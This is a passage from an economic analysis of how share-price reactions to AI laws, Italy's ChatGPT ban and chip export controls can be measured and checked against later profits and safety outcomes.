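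Studies of research and patents disagree about whether export controls spur Chinese innovation. Liu and colleagues find that Chinese companies spent more on research after being placed on an export-control list, while *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) finds no increase. For AI chips, a more direct test would compare the performance and output of Chinese processors with those of the American processors that the controls withhold.

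## What reactions to AI laws reveal

An export control takes customers away from a supplier, so investors usually have a reason to sell its shares. But an AI law affects a developer's profits in several ways, some of which raise its share price, so a rise after the announcement doesn't show that the law is weak.

### How a law can raise or lower a share price

| Channel | Effect on the share price | Firms that should react most |
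|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | − | Small firms, for which a fixed cost is a larger share of value |
| Lost or delayed products | − | Firms whose main product the law restricts |
| Protection from smaller rivals | + | Large firms that can spread the cost over more sales |
| Greater customer trust | + | Firms selling to cautious buyers, such as hospitals |
| Lower legal uncertainty | + | Firms planning large investments in AI |

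AI laws can protect large companies from smaller rivals because much compliance work costs about the same for any company. If documenting a model costs $5 million, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 25% for a start-up with $20 million. If the start-up gives up, the large company may win its customers.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, offers a comparison. Its damage to investment may be largest for small technology ventures seeking venture capital, according to *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) reports that American investors made 13% fewer venture deals in the EU after the GDPR took effect, but that the pullback later eased. Start-up advocates quoted by S&P Global make a similar complaint about state AI laws, including New York's RAISE Act. But the RAISE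 Act covers only large developers, so it should do little to protect those developers from smaller rivals.

Legal uncertainty matters partly because investors discount risky profits more heavily. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang Renjie (2026) studied the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They judged how well each firm managed social risks by its environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. Low-scoring firms did 4 percentage points worse than high-scoring ones, after controlling for how much AI could raise their productivity. The gap came mainly from social scores, particularly for data privacy and security. Option prices also implied a greater risk of large losses, so Ceccarelli and Wang Renjie conclude that investors had raised the discount rate.

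If a law reduced such risks, the discount rate should fall and share prices should rise. Suppose a company will earn $90 billion next year, its profits will grow by 5% a year, and investors discount them at 8%. Its value is next year's profit divided by the difference between the two rates:

$90 billion ÷ (0.08 − 0.05) = $3 trillion

If the law lowers the discount rate to 7.9%, the company's value rises by about $100 billion, to about $3.1 trillion, enough to hide almost any compliance cost.

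Large firms' shares can rise on news of an AI law because the law protects them from smaller rivals, or because it is weaker than investors had feared. Smaller companies' shares help distinguish these explanations. They should fall if the law protects large firms, but gain most if investors are relieved that the law is weak, since a strict law would have hurt small companies most.

### Looking for a $100 million cost in a $3 trillion company

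If an AI law costs a $3 trillion company a one-time $100 million, the cost is about 0.003% of the company's value. An ordinary daily move of 1% in its share price changes that value by $30 billion, or 300 times the cost of the law.

If the company's daily noise is 1%, a one-day abnormal return has to reach about 2%, or $59 billion, to be statistically significant. A 30-minute event window lowers the threshold to about $16 billion if noise builds up evenly through the day. Averaging over many laws doesn't help enough either, because an analyst would need about 700,000 independent announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.003%.

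Larger costs are also hard to see in share prices. If complying with a law costs a $3 trillion company $100 million a year, and investors value the company at 30 times its annual profit, the law lowers its value by $3 billion, or 0.1%. If the company has $300 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue under the EU AI Act would be $9 billion, which would lower its value by 0.3% even if investors were certain it would have to pay.

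If the law instead forces the company to withdraw a service that makes up 3% of its value, the company loses $90 billion, enough to show up in a one-day test. So for the largest companies, an event study can detect lost products or big changes in competition and risk, but not the cost of paperwork. At a company worth $2 billion, the same $100 million cost is 5% of its value, and an analyst would have a reasonable chance of detecting it.

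### The EU's proposal of April 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on Wednesday 21 April 2021. Before the US market opened, Kahn (2021) reported in *Europe proposes strict A.I. regulation* that the rules could become a de facto standard for much of the world. The American think tank ITIF (2021) predicted significant costs for European businesses and consumers. If investors had agreed and had seen the proposal only as a cost, companies that were expanding in AI and did much of their business in the EU should have lost the most value.

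*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, finds by contrast that firms with both a deep EU presence and fast AI hiring had higher returns around the announcement. The paper attributes this to "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience of European regulation that helps a firm cope with new rules. The effect was stronger for firms with high-risk AI, a stable and concentrated EU presence, or earlier compliance experience. Size, foreign exposure and lobbying didn't explain the higher returns.

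Higher returns for one combination of traits don't show that the proposal raised share prices in general. Here are invented abnormal returns for four groups of firms:

| | Slow AI hiring | Fast AI hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Small EU presence | −0.5% | −1.5% |
| Large EU presence | −1.0% | −1.0% |

Firms with a large EU presence did 0.5 points better than those with a small one among fast hirers, but 0.5 points worse among slow hirers. A large EU presence was therefore 1 point more favorable for fast hirers than for slow hirers, although every group lost value. This would fit a law that harms all firms but harms experienced ones less.

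The finding also depends on one date, so Cohn and colleagues' objection applies to it. Other news on 21 April could have favoured the same firms. Two of the IMF paper's other results make that less likely. First, the effect was stronger for high-risk AI, where the proposal placed its heaviest duties, as we would expect if the proposal caused it. Second, the firms with a deep EU presence and growing AI staff went on to earn a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their peers were less established there. This suggests they took business from less experienced competitors, although firms already expanding in Europe might have done so without the law.

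The proposal also differed from the law that emerged in December 2023 after what White & Case's *Dawn of the EU's AI Act* describes as months of intensive negotiations. The 2021 returns therefore provide little evidence of what investors expected the final duties for general-purpose models to cost chatbot companies.

Another European study seems to contradict the IMF paper. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) examined 526 AI announcements by companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index between 2015 and 2024. Share prices fell by an average of 0.176% over three days. They fell less when the company named a specific technology or worked with AI specialists, and less after ChatGPT's release. References to EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference.

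The events are companies' own announcements, so this isn't really a test of the AI Act. Investors already knew about the EU rules when a company mentioned them. They might have learned from the mention that the company was preparing to comply, but not that the law had changed.

The test may also have been too weak to find an effect. For an average of −0.176% over 526 announcements to be significant at the 5% level, the typical noise in each three-day return can't have been much more than 2.1%. If it was 2.1% and 50 of the announcements mentioned EU rules, the difference between those 50 and the rest would have to reach about 0.6 percentage points to be significant, more than three times the average reaction. Referring to the AI Act could therefore have doubled or cancelled the usual fall without the test detecting it.

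### President Biden's order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which investors could take as a sign of stricter regulation even though it wasn't a statute. Kris Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the order's effects on American companies that were just starting with AI ("Starters") and those that already used it heavily ("Elites").

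Kris Shen measured each company's exposure to AI by the share of AI terms in its earnings calls and sorted companies into five groups by exposure. Shen then calculated their cumulative abnormal returns from the first to the tenth trading day after the order. The most exposed group did 1.84 percentage points worse than the least exposed, with a t-statistic of −2.49. The gap shrank when Shen removed the largest fifth of companies. After ChatGPT's release, the most exposed group did 1.49 points better than the least exposed, and this gap shrank when Shen removed the smallest fifth. Shen concludes that regulation matters more to Elites, which tend to be large, and new opportunities matter more to Starters, which tend to be small.

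The estimate of −1.84 points has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to −3.3, if the standard error properly allows for news that moved many AI-exposed companies together. The event window also leaves out the day of the order, when investors would normally react most, and includes two weeks in which many American companies report quarterly results. The market model used only one factor. If the market rose 5% during the window and the model overstated the difference in beta between the two groups by 0.1, half a point of the gap would come from that error.

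As a check, Kris Shen applied the same calculation to Trump's election in 2016 and Biden's in 2020. The gaps were −0.75 and −0.27 points, neither significant. That is reassuring, but two other dates are too few to show how often a gap of 1.84 points appears by chance.

The companies that lost value in 2023 should have regained some of it when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This is hard to test because the DeepSeek sell-off followed within days, so a ten-day window would capture both events.

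### Policy news and legal clarity

A longer study suggests that some companies benefit from AI policy news. Yanhui Shen's *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measures daily coverage of four kinds of AI risk, using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025. Shen then estimates how each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in coverage of each kind.

Only the measure labelled "misinformation" was reliably related to later returns. Shares that moved most positively with it returned 0.49% to 0.57% more a month than those at the other extreme, after adjusting for standard factors. Despite the label, the coverage peaked mainly around policy events, such as the development and passage of the EU AI Act, American executive orders and state AI laws. Yanhui Shen therefore interprets a rise in the measure as a sign that the law is becoming clearer.

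In this interpretation, companies that do well when policy becomes clearer do badly when it becomes more uncertain. Investors dislike shares that lose value in uncertain times, so they pay less for them and earn higher returns on average. The interpretation also fits the fact that these companies invest more than others, because legal uncertainty makes large investments riskier.

The evidence for clarity is indirect, since a burst of articles about a law can just as easily make its terms seem more uncertain. The higher returns also appear before ChatGPT, when the EU had proposed its Act but not passed it and Biden had not yet signed his order, so those earlier returns can't have been compensation for exposure to the later events.

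Kris Shen counts the 2023 executive order as bad news for companies with high AI exposure, while Yanhui Shen counts such orders among the events that made policy clearer. Both can be right, because an order can lower the profits that a heavy AI user expects and also make them more predictable. The two studies also sort companies differently, and companies that talk a lot about AI may not be the ones whose shares rise with policy news.

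### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The largest reported market reaction to AI regulation followed Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy until 28 April. The ban enforced an existing law, but it is a useful case because the authority gave no warning, so investors had little chance to price it in.

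In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could help with or replace to less exposed firms. A portfolio that bought shares in two highly exposed sectors and sold shares in less exposed ones lost 1.50% in three days and 5.48% over the whole ban. When they matched Italian firms with similar firms elsewhere in Europe, the more exposed Italian firms lost about 9%.

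Losing ChatGPT for four weeks can't explain a 9% fall in a firm's value. Suppose the tool raised an exposed firm's profit by 10%, a high estimate for a product released only months earlier. Four weeks without it would cost the firm 0.8% of one year's profit, or about 0.03% of its value if it was worth 30 times its annual profit. To justify a 9% fall, investors had to expect the firm to lose 9% of all its future profits.

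Investors may have taken Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a sign that Europe would restrict AI for years. Google's rival chatbot, Bard, didn't launch in the EU until July 2023. Bertomeu and colleagues find no notable recovery in the share prices of exposed firms in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that investors had lost confidence in those firms' long-run prospects.

But something unrelated to the ban could also explain why the exposed firms' shares didn't recover. Most of the loss came after the first three days, although investors should have priced in a surprise ban quickly. By 6 April many people expected ChatGPT to return, which should have raised these firms' share prices. Comparing Italian firms with similar European ones removes the effect of industry-wide news, but not of news specific to exposed Italian firms.

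The ban may also have lowered prices by making shares harder to trade. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares widened during the ban. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later article by the same researchers, reports that analysts based in Italy used AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Investors may pay less for a share that is costly to trade and hard to research, even if the company's profits are unchanged.

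Data on software developers help show how much the ban disrupted work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered. Developers could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. Employees of listed companies may have found this harder, but the quick recovery still suggests that lost work accounted for a small part of the 9%.

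Smaller and newer firms suffered most in Italy, whereas Kris Shen found that large firms drove the reaction to Biden's order. The Italian ban took away a cheap tool that small firms had used to catch up with larger ones, while the American order raised the prospect of new obligations for companies that already relied heavily on AI.

The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that large listed companies may have gained slightly because the ban held back smaller private rivals. An analyst who looked only at the national index would have seen no effect, even if the ban had moved value from one group of companies to another.

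### State and local laws

*AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (Gies College of Business, 2025) summarises a study of American state and local AI laws by Ciconte, Rozario and Urcan, accounting researchers at the University of Illinois. Shareholders responded favourably to laws against the misuse of AI, and firms' risk fell. The researchers attribute this to real changes in firms' behaviour, such as hiring executives to watch for harm from AI and ensure compliance, which makes fines less likely.

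A companion paper finds that AI laws reduced innovation, largely because the rules differed from place to place and left firms unsure what they could do. The drop in innovation could explain why risk fell even though uncertain rules should make firms riskier. Innovation often fails, so a firm that abandons its most experimental projects becomes safer as well as less innovative. Lower risk therefore doesn't by itself show that the laws made firms' use of AI safer. An analyst could check whether risk fell as much at firms that kept innovating.

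The effect of AI rules also depends on their content. *Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) studied AI standards around the world and found that technical standards, such as rules for exchanging data, encouraged investment, while frameworks for privacy and social concerns discouraged it. Standards raised firm value gradually as they matured, so an event window of a few days would miss most of the gain unless investors foresaw it.

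### Four announcements that still need a study

Nobody seems to have published abnormal returns for the veto of California's SB 1047, the signing of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, or the EU's proposal to delay its high-risk rules. Raw price changes on those days are easy to find, but they can't substitute for abnormal returns.

The veto of SB 1047 is the most promising of the American cases because it followed what the law firm Linklaters called weeks of uncertainty, so it must have given investors new information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September 2024, so the first trading day afterwards was Monday. If the bill would have lowered a developer's value by 0.5%, and investors had given the veto an even chance, the shares should have risen by only about 0.25%.

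Even that assumes the alternative to SB 1047 was no law. But Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom asked for a future bill aimed at high-risk uses of AI, so the return on the Monday would reflect the difference between SB 1047 and whatever investors expected to replace it. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. According to the law firm Jones Walker, it focuses on transparency and leaves out SB 1047's mandatory safety protocols and shutdown capabilities.

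SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require large developers to write documents and file reports, so their direct costs are too small for an event study to detect. Federal opposition makes the laws' effects even harder to measure. The law firm Alston & Bird expected the Trump administration to challenge state AI laws within months of the RAISE Act, so even a surprise signing would have left the law's costs uncertain.

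The EU delay could be a better test because it affects companies that sell software for high-risk uses such as hiring. Some of them are small enough that compliance affects their value. An analyst could compare them with similar software companies whose products fall outside the high-risk rules.

Delaying the EU AI Act may not be good news for AI firms. A delay postpones their costs, and Funcas argues that it would improve legal certainty by giving officials time to finish the technical standards. But if the IMF paper is right that experienced firms gain an advantage from the Act, a delay postpones that advantage too. Shares in firms with a deep EU presence and fast AI hiring should then do worse than shares in other AI firms when the delay becomes more likely. If they do better, that would count against the IMF paper's explanation.

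### What no reaction can tell us

A null result is most useful for ruling out large effects. Suppose a $3 trillion company, whose daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1%, has an abnormal return of exactly zero on the day of a surprise law. The 95% confidence interval for the law's effect runs from a loss of $59 billion to a gain of $59 billion. An analyst can reject a lobbyist's forecast that the law will cost the company $150 billion, but not a forecast of $10 billion, and she can't tell whether compliance will cost $100 million or $1 billion.

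The range is wider if investors expected the law. If they had already given it an 80% chance, the interval for its full effect is five times as wide, almost $300 billion in either direction, so it includes the $150 billion forecast.

If a company's stock shows a return of zero when an AI law is announced, investors may have expected the law to cost little or expected governments not to enforce it. They may also have expected high costs and equally large gains from trust or weaker competition. These explanations imply very different things about whether the law will change what developers do, and the return alone doesn't show which is right. The return also doesn't measure any harm the law prevents to people outside the company. To find out whether the law is working, an analyst has to look at what developers do after it takes effect, such as whether they run the required tests, delay unsafe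 models and report incidents.

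## Checking price reactions against later outcomes

An abnormal return is a forecast of profit, so an analyst can compare it with actual profits a few years later. It is too early to do this for AI laws, because most of the duties they impose began in 2025 or later. But researchers have run good tests on trade policy, and they have followed Chinese and American firms for years after export controls.

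### Turning a return into a prediction

The analyst should first write down which outcome she will check and when. Suppose a chipmaker is worth 30 times its annual profit, and its shares fall 3% on news of a control. If investors think the loss is permanent, they expect profit to be 3% lower in every future year. If they think it will last five years, they expect profit to be 18% lower in each of them, because the fall equals 0.9 years' profit (3% of 30) spread over five years. If she chooses between these readings after seeing the accounts, she can make a bad forecast look good.

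For a permanent change, the prediction is:

predicted change in profit = abnormal return × E ÷ (1 − p)

E is the share of the company's value that belongs to shareholders rather than lenders, and p is the probability that investors gave the policy beforehand. E matters because operating profit (profit before interest) pays both groups, but shareholders bear nearly all of the loss. With a return of −3%, E of 80% and p of 50%, the prediction is −4.8%. If the news also made investors demand a higher return for holding shares, the analyst has to remove the part of the fall due to that before calculating the prediction.

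One company's later results can't reliably show whether investors judged a policy's effect correctly. Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year after Washington restricted the H20, but demand for AI chips had soared everywhere, so investors may still have been right to expect a loss. Checking their forecast would require comparing Nvidia's revenue with what it would have been without the restriction, which nobody can observe.

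Comparing many companies gets around much of this problem. The analyst calculates a prediction for each one and fits the following equation to their accounts from before and after the policy:

log(profit) = company effect + year effect + β × prediction × after + error

"After" is 1 in the years following the policy and 0 before it. The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the year effect removes whatever changed all their profits equally, such as a recession. If β is 1, companies' relative profits changed by as much as investors predicted. If β is 2, the changes were twice as large as predicted, and if it is 0, the returns did not help predict them. Price moves unrelated to future profit pull β towards zero.

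News unrelated to the policy can raise the score. If a company announces a successful product on the day of a policy announcement, its shares rise and its profit later grows. A good score therefore shows that investors forecast profit well, but not that the policy caused the change in profit. To judge whether it did, the analyst can repeat the test with returns from random dates and see how much higher the score is for the policy dates.

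### China's permanent trade status

Until 2000 the United States gave Chinese goods its normal low tariffs only a year at a time. The president had to renew them each year, and Congress could overturn the renewal. Without renewal, tariffs would have risen by an average of 29 percentage points across industries. A law granting permanent normal trade relations removed that threat without changing the tariffs themselves.

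Greenland, Ion and colleagues (2022), in *Using Equity Market Reactions to Infer Exposure to Trade Liberalization*, measured US companies' abnormal returns around five steps in the law's passage, from its introduction in the House of Representatives in May 2000 to President Clinton's signature in October. They included the day of each step and the two trading days on either side, 25 days in all, and averaged the daily abnormal returns for each of 5,378 companies. They then tested whether those averages predicted how the companies' results changed between the years before the law and the years from 2001 to 2006.

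Companies with higher returns later did better. A return one standard deviation higher was associated with about 14% more operating profit and 10% more employment. It was also associated with a 2.6 percentage point lower risk of leaving the stock exchange through bankruptcy or contraction, compared with an average risk of 16.9%. Among computer makers, Apple and Dell had positive abnormal returns and later thrived, partly by using Chinese supply chains. Gateway, which tried to build its computers only in the United States, had a negative abnormal return and shrank.

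Investors predicted the direction of these changes better than their size. One standard deviation in returns was about 1.04 percentage points a day, or 26% over the 25 days. If that had been a forecast of permanent profit, profits should have differed by about 26% before adjusting for debt, but they differed by 14%. Much of the variation in returns was probably noise. If a typical share had daily noise of 4%, noise alone would have given the 25-day averages a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

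To see how much of the result came from the trade law, Greenland and colleagues repeated the calculation a thousand times, each time using five random dates from the same year. Returns on random dates also tended to predict later profit. For the real dates, one extra percentage point of daily return went with roughly 13% more profit, compared with about 4% for the average random draw, so nearly a third of the relationship might have appeared without the law. The real dates still ranked at the 97th and 99th percentiles of the random draws for the two outcomes tested, profit and employment.

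This test also helps with the objection that the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, when many technology companies lost value and later did badly. Random dates from that year would pick up the same pattern. When Greenland and colleagues added the random-date returns to their main regression, the estimate for the real dates barely changed.

The method worked less well for the free trade agreement between Canada and the United States. Whether the agreement took effect depended on the Canadian election of November 1988, so Greenland and colleagues used returns around that date. These predicted later profits at US service companies, which gained better access to Canada, but not at goods producers. Investors weren't necessarily wrong about the goods producers, because the two countries phased in their tariff cuts over ten years, and the same companies tended to gain from lower Canadian tariffs and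 lose from lower American ones. The size of the tariff cuts didn't predict these companies' results either.

Neither test measures the policy's effect on the whole economy. The returns cover only publicly traded companies, and the market model removes any effect on the whole market. Investors may also have underestimated the China law's total effect, because China's economy grew faster in the following years than the International Monetary Fund had forecast.

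### The tariff announcements of 2018 and 2019

Amiti, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Trade Protection, Stock Market Returns, and Welfare*, convert returns into predicted profits more carefully. They study eleven days on which investors first learned of tariffs that the United States or China later imposed. The US stock market fell a total of 11.5% on those days. Companies that imported from China did 3.1 percentage points worse than others over the six American announcements, after adjusting for beta. Companies that exported to China did almost 4 points worse over the same announcements, which suggests investors expected Beijing to retaliate.

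For each company, Amiti and colleagues adjust the share return for debt, then add back the part of the fall that came from higher discount rates. They estimate that part from interest rates, option prices and other market data. The remainder is the change investors expected in cash flow, which the researchers compare with companies' accounts from 2013 to 2024.

The resulting β was 1.26, with a standard error of 0.35. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.9, so it excludes zero and includes 1, the value for a perfect forecast. When investors expected one company's cash flow to fall 10% more than another's, it fell about 12% more on average. The same predictions also forecast sales, employment and investment, with coefficients of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.91.

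Compared with the China trade law, this is better evidence that investors can forecast the size of a policy's effect on profit. But the regression uses the logarithm of profit, so it leaves out any year in which a company made no profit and may miss the companies that the tariffs hurt most. The main results also lack a comparison with random dates, so some of the agreement could come from other news about the same companies on the days of the tariff announcements.

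Amiti and colleagues also checked whether the companies that lost most on the announcement days later recovered. On average, the differences in value from those days remained at the end of 2023, so panic selling is an unlikely explanation for the losses. Their persistence is only weak evidence that investors understood tariffs especially well, because price changes on ordinary days should last too.

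The researchers then estimate the American population's loss from the tariffs. In their model, wages follow companies' cash flows, so share prices contain information about workers' incomes as well as shareholders'. After adjusting for debt and weighting companies to resemble the whole economy, they estimate that company value fell by 7.0%. Higher discount rates explain 2.5 points of that, and tariff revenue offsets at most 0.6 points. The remaining loss is equivalent to a permanent 3.9% cut in consumption, compared with about 0.3% in conventional trade models.

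That total is much less certain than the comparison between companies. Its standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from a loss of 9.0% to a gain of 1.2%. Measuring returns over three days instead of one shrinks the estimated loss to 1.2%. Dropping one variable from the discount-rate model shrinks it to 0.8%, and dropping a different one raises it to 7.2%. An earlier draft, *Trade Protection, Stock-Market Returns, and Welfare* (Amiti, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), put the loss at 3%. We can't tell from the company accounts which figure is right, because the year effects remove any change that all companies shared.

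The same difficulty would affect an estimate of a chip control's total cost to the US economy. Amiti and colleagues found that executive orders and other non-tariff actions against China barely moved the US market in those years, and concluded that most were little more than symbolic. That conclusion doesn't follow for export controls, because a control can cut several suppliers' profits by a tenth without visibly moving an index of thousands of companies.

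AI policy also affects too few companies for a precise score. The tariff regression uses 14,463 yearly observations, or about 1,200 companies a year. With 30 similar companies, the standard error of β would be about six times as large, or 2.2, and the analyst could hardly tell a perfect forecast from a worthless one. Chip controls may affect companies' profits more unequally than tariffs did, which would make the test more precise, but probably not precise enough.

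### Supplier losses and research budgets

Investors correctly foresaw, on average, that export controls would hurt American suppliers. Shares in these companies fell when BIS listed their Chinese customers, and their revenue and employment then fell relative to similar exporters. A stricter test would be whether the suppliers whose shares fell furthest later lost the most profit, but nobody seems to have published one. It would need a sample of listings chosen without looking at the returns, unlike the sample Crosignani and colleagues used for their yearly regressions.

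Research spending seems to tell a different story. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* follows the 30 companies that made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index in September 2024. It compares their spending on research and development (R&D) in the two years before and after each of two controls:

| Control | Change in R&D at affected companies | Change in R&D at other companies |
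|---|---|---|
| Huawei's listing, May 2019 | About +30% | About +30% |
| Chip rules, October 2022 | +68% | +27% |

Patent filings also rose after Huawei's listing, by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. CSIS manually searched earnings calls held after the listing and found no manager who reported that the controls had reduced innovation.

These results are good evidence against the claim that the controls made research at American and allied chip companies collapse, but they don't show that investors were wrong to sell chip shares in October 2022. The companies affected by the new rules also gained the most from the AI boom, which CSIS offers as a possible explanation for the results. If those companies would have raised their research spending by 80% without the controls, then the controls reduced it, but a comparison with the other group's 27% would not show the reduction.

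The choice of companies also makes a reassuring answer more likely. A company that shrank badly after 2022 might have dropped out of the index by September 2024. CSIS also relied on what managers had told investors to decide which companies were affected. A better comparison group would be companies that relied equally on the AI boom for sales but had few Chinese customers.

### What happened to listed Chinese companies

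Albertson and colleagues estimate that revenue fell by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36% at Chinese companies on the Entity List. The fall in revenue grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, though the five-year figure covers only companies that BIS listed before 2020. Revenue fell soonest at electronics and computer firms.

However, there was no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, which indicates how well a company can carry its debts. This matters for scoring because share prices forecast profit rather than revenue. If a listing makes a company much smaller but leaves its total profit about the same, a small fall in its share price could be an accurate forecast, even if the control has denied it most of the American parts it wanted.

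Profits may not have held up so well. Albertson and colleagues started with 1,227 listed Chinese companies and had enough data on only 149. They required at least three years of accounts after the listing, so companies that quickly failed or stopped reporting are missing. Their main profit measure is a logarithm, so it leaves out years with losses. The revenue estimate could be too high, because some listed companies may have moved business to new affiliates that BIS hadn't yet listed. The data don't show how often that happened.

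The average company in this sample also differs from the main targets of AI policy. Before its listing, it had 637 employees and annual revenue of about ¥700 million ($100 million). Huawei and SMIC are far larger and matter much more to the Chinese government, which has good reason to support them through a control that would severely damage an ordinary company.

### Did investors foresee substitution?

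Chinese suppliers' shares rose around Entity List announcements, but the timing was odd, so the rise is weak evidence that investors expected Chinese goods to replace American ones. Experience with an older export control suggests, though, that this expectation would have been reasonable.

In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain exports to China if the seller knew, or should have known, that they were for military use. Its draft rule covered 77 categories of goods, but after a review officials dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped goods.

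The control cut the affected companies' imports of controlled goods by 89.5% from the United States and 55.4% from the world as a whole, relative to their earlier average, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost US imports. The affected companies also raised R&D spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. The increase in innovation began quickly, grew over time and came mainly from companies not owned by the state.

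Chinese companies that had supplied the same kinds of goods responded more narrowly. Their patent applications in technologies related to the controlled goods more than quadrupled, while their other applications didn't rise significantly. One would expect this if they saw a chance to replace American exporters.

The two groups of importers may have differed for other reasons. Officials kept controls on the goods that mattered most to China's military and took into account whether other countries also sold them. If Beijing was putting more money into military technology at the same time, some of the extra research would have happened anyway. The effect was concentrated in private companies, which is some evidence against this explanation, though the Chinese government funds private companies too.

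More patents don't prove that the companies developed good substitutes. A company that files for a patent may never produce a part that works as well as the American one. The extra research also cost the affected importers money. A company that raises its R&D spending by half because it can no longer buy a component is worse off until the research pays for itself, so its share price could fall while it becomes more innovative.

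Nobody seems to have tested whether the Chinese companies with the largest share-price gains later produced the best substitutes. An analyst could rank Chinese makers of chips and chipmaking equipment by their abnormal returns after the October 2022 and December 2024 export controls, then compare that ranking with what they were selling in 2027. The number and performance of their products would be a better measure than profit, because a chip shortage can raise profit even if the products don't improve.

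### Computing power and AI capability

The chip controls since 2022 are meant to limit the computing power and AI available to China, and no study seems to have checked share prices against either outcome. One reason is that the available figures on China's computing power are poor. Chinese developers can get it in several ways:

| Source of computing power | Recent figure | Problem with the figure |
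|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Ascend chips | Capacity for two models expected to rise from tens of thousands a month to more than 100,000 | A market expectation rather than measured output |
| Licensed Nvidia chips | $2.4 billion in the quarter reported in November 2026 | Nvidia has since stopped these shipments |
| Chips sold to Chinese subsidiaries abroad | Hundreds of thousands | One industry source's estimate |
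| Chips rented from foreign owners | No reliable total | Owners may not know who the final user is |
| Smuggled chips | No reliable total | Buyers and sellers hide the trade |

These figures can't simply be added together. At an assumed price of $30,000 per licensed Nvidia chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, or about 27,000 a month. That is a small number compared with Huawei's expected capacity, but it doesn't account for how powerful each chip is. A useful total would multiply the number of each type of chip by its processing performance, then adjust for idle time and for how well the chips work in a large cluster. It would also count a chip only once if a Chinese subsidiary buys it and rents it to another Chinese company.

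The strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model shows that the controls did not keep every Chinese developer far behind. The controls may still have had an effect, because Moonshot might have caught up sooner or served many more users with free access to Nvidia's chips. If Moonshot used restricted chips, as a White House official alleged, the model is evidence of evasion rather than of what a developer can do without American chips.

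The companies that matter most to such a test often weren't publicly traded when their share prices would have been useful. Huawei still isn't, and neither Z.AI nor MiniMax was when BIS issued its October 2022 rules. Alibaba and Tencent were, but AI was too small a part of their value for their returns to provide a precise forecast of how good China's AI models would be in 2026.

The remote access rule of November 2026 offers a better opportunity, because an analyst can still write down her predictions before the outcomes are known. The Malaysian company MN Holdings had an abnormal return of nearly −15% on the first trading day after the news. Assuming that the rule was a complete surprise, that the loss is permanent and that shareholders own 80% of the company's value, investors expect its operating profit to be about 12% lower than without the rule. The analyst could check this at the end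 of 2028 by comparing Malaysian data-centre companies that depend heavily on Chinese customers with those that don't.

For AI capability, she could predict now that Chinese developers that rented many chips abroad will fall behind those that relied on chips at home. By the end of 2027, she could compare how much computing power each group used to train its best model and how long each took to match a given American model. If the developers whose shares fell most in November 2026 then lost the most ground, investors would have forecast something about capability as well as profit. Only a handful of developers are publicly traded, so even a clear result would only be suggestive.

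## Where shareholder value and safety part ways

Even if investors forecast a policy's effect on profit perfectly, the market reaction could reveal nothing about its effect on safety. A company's profit leaves out most of the harm its products could do to other people, and its share price doesn't reflect futures in which money has lost its value.

### Harm that shareholders don't pay for

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. The patients suffer the harm, which economists call an externality because it falls on outsiders. The developer loses profit only if customers leave, a regulator fines it or a court awards damages. Investors who expect none of these to happen have no reason to sell the developer's shares.

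Even when courts make the developer pay, limited liability caps what shareholders can lose. If the damages exceed everything the developer owns, it goes bankrupt and its shares become worthless, but nobody can claim the shareholders' other property. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million.

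Now suppose a law halves the chance of disaster and costs the developer $400 million. The law prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm, about six times its cost. Shareholders would have borne only $250 million of that harm, so the company's value falls by $150 million, or 0.3%. Investors have forecast profit correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude from the fall that the law does more harm than good.

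A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money on many of them in a disaster, so its managers may want the law to pass. They would still pay less for the developer's shares afterwards, because the fund benefits from the law through its other holdings.

### When money would be worthless

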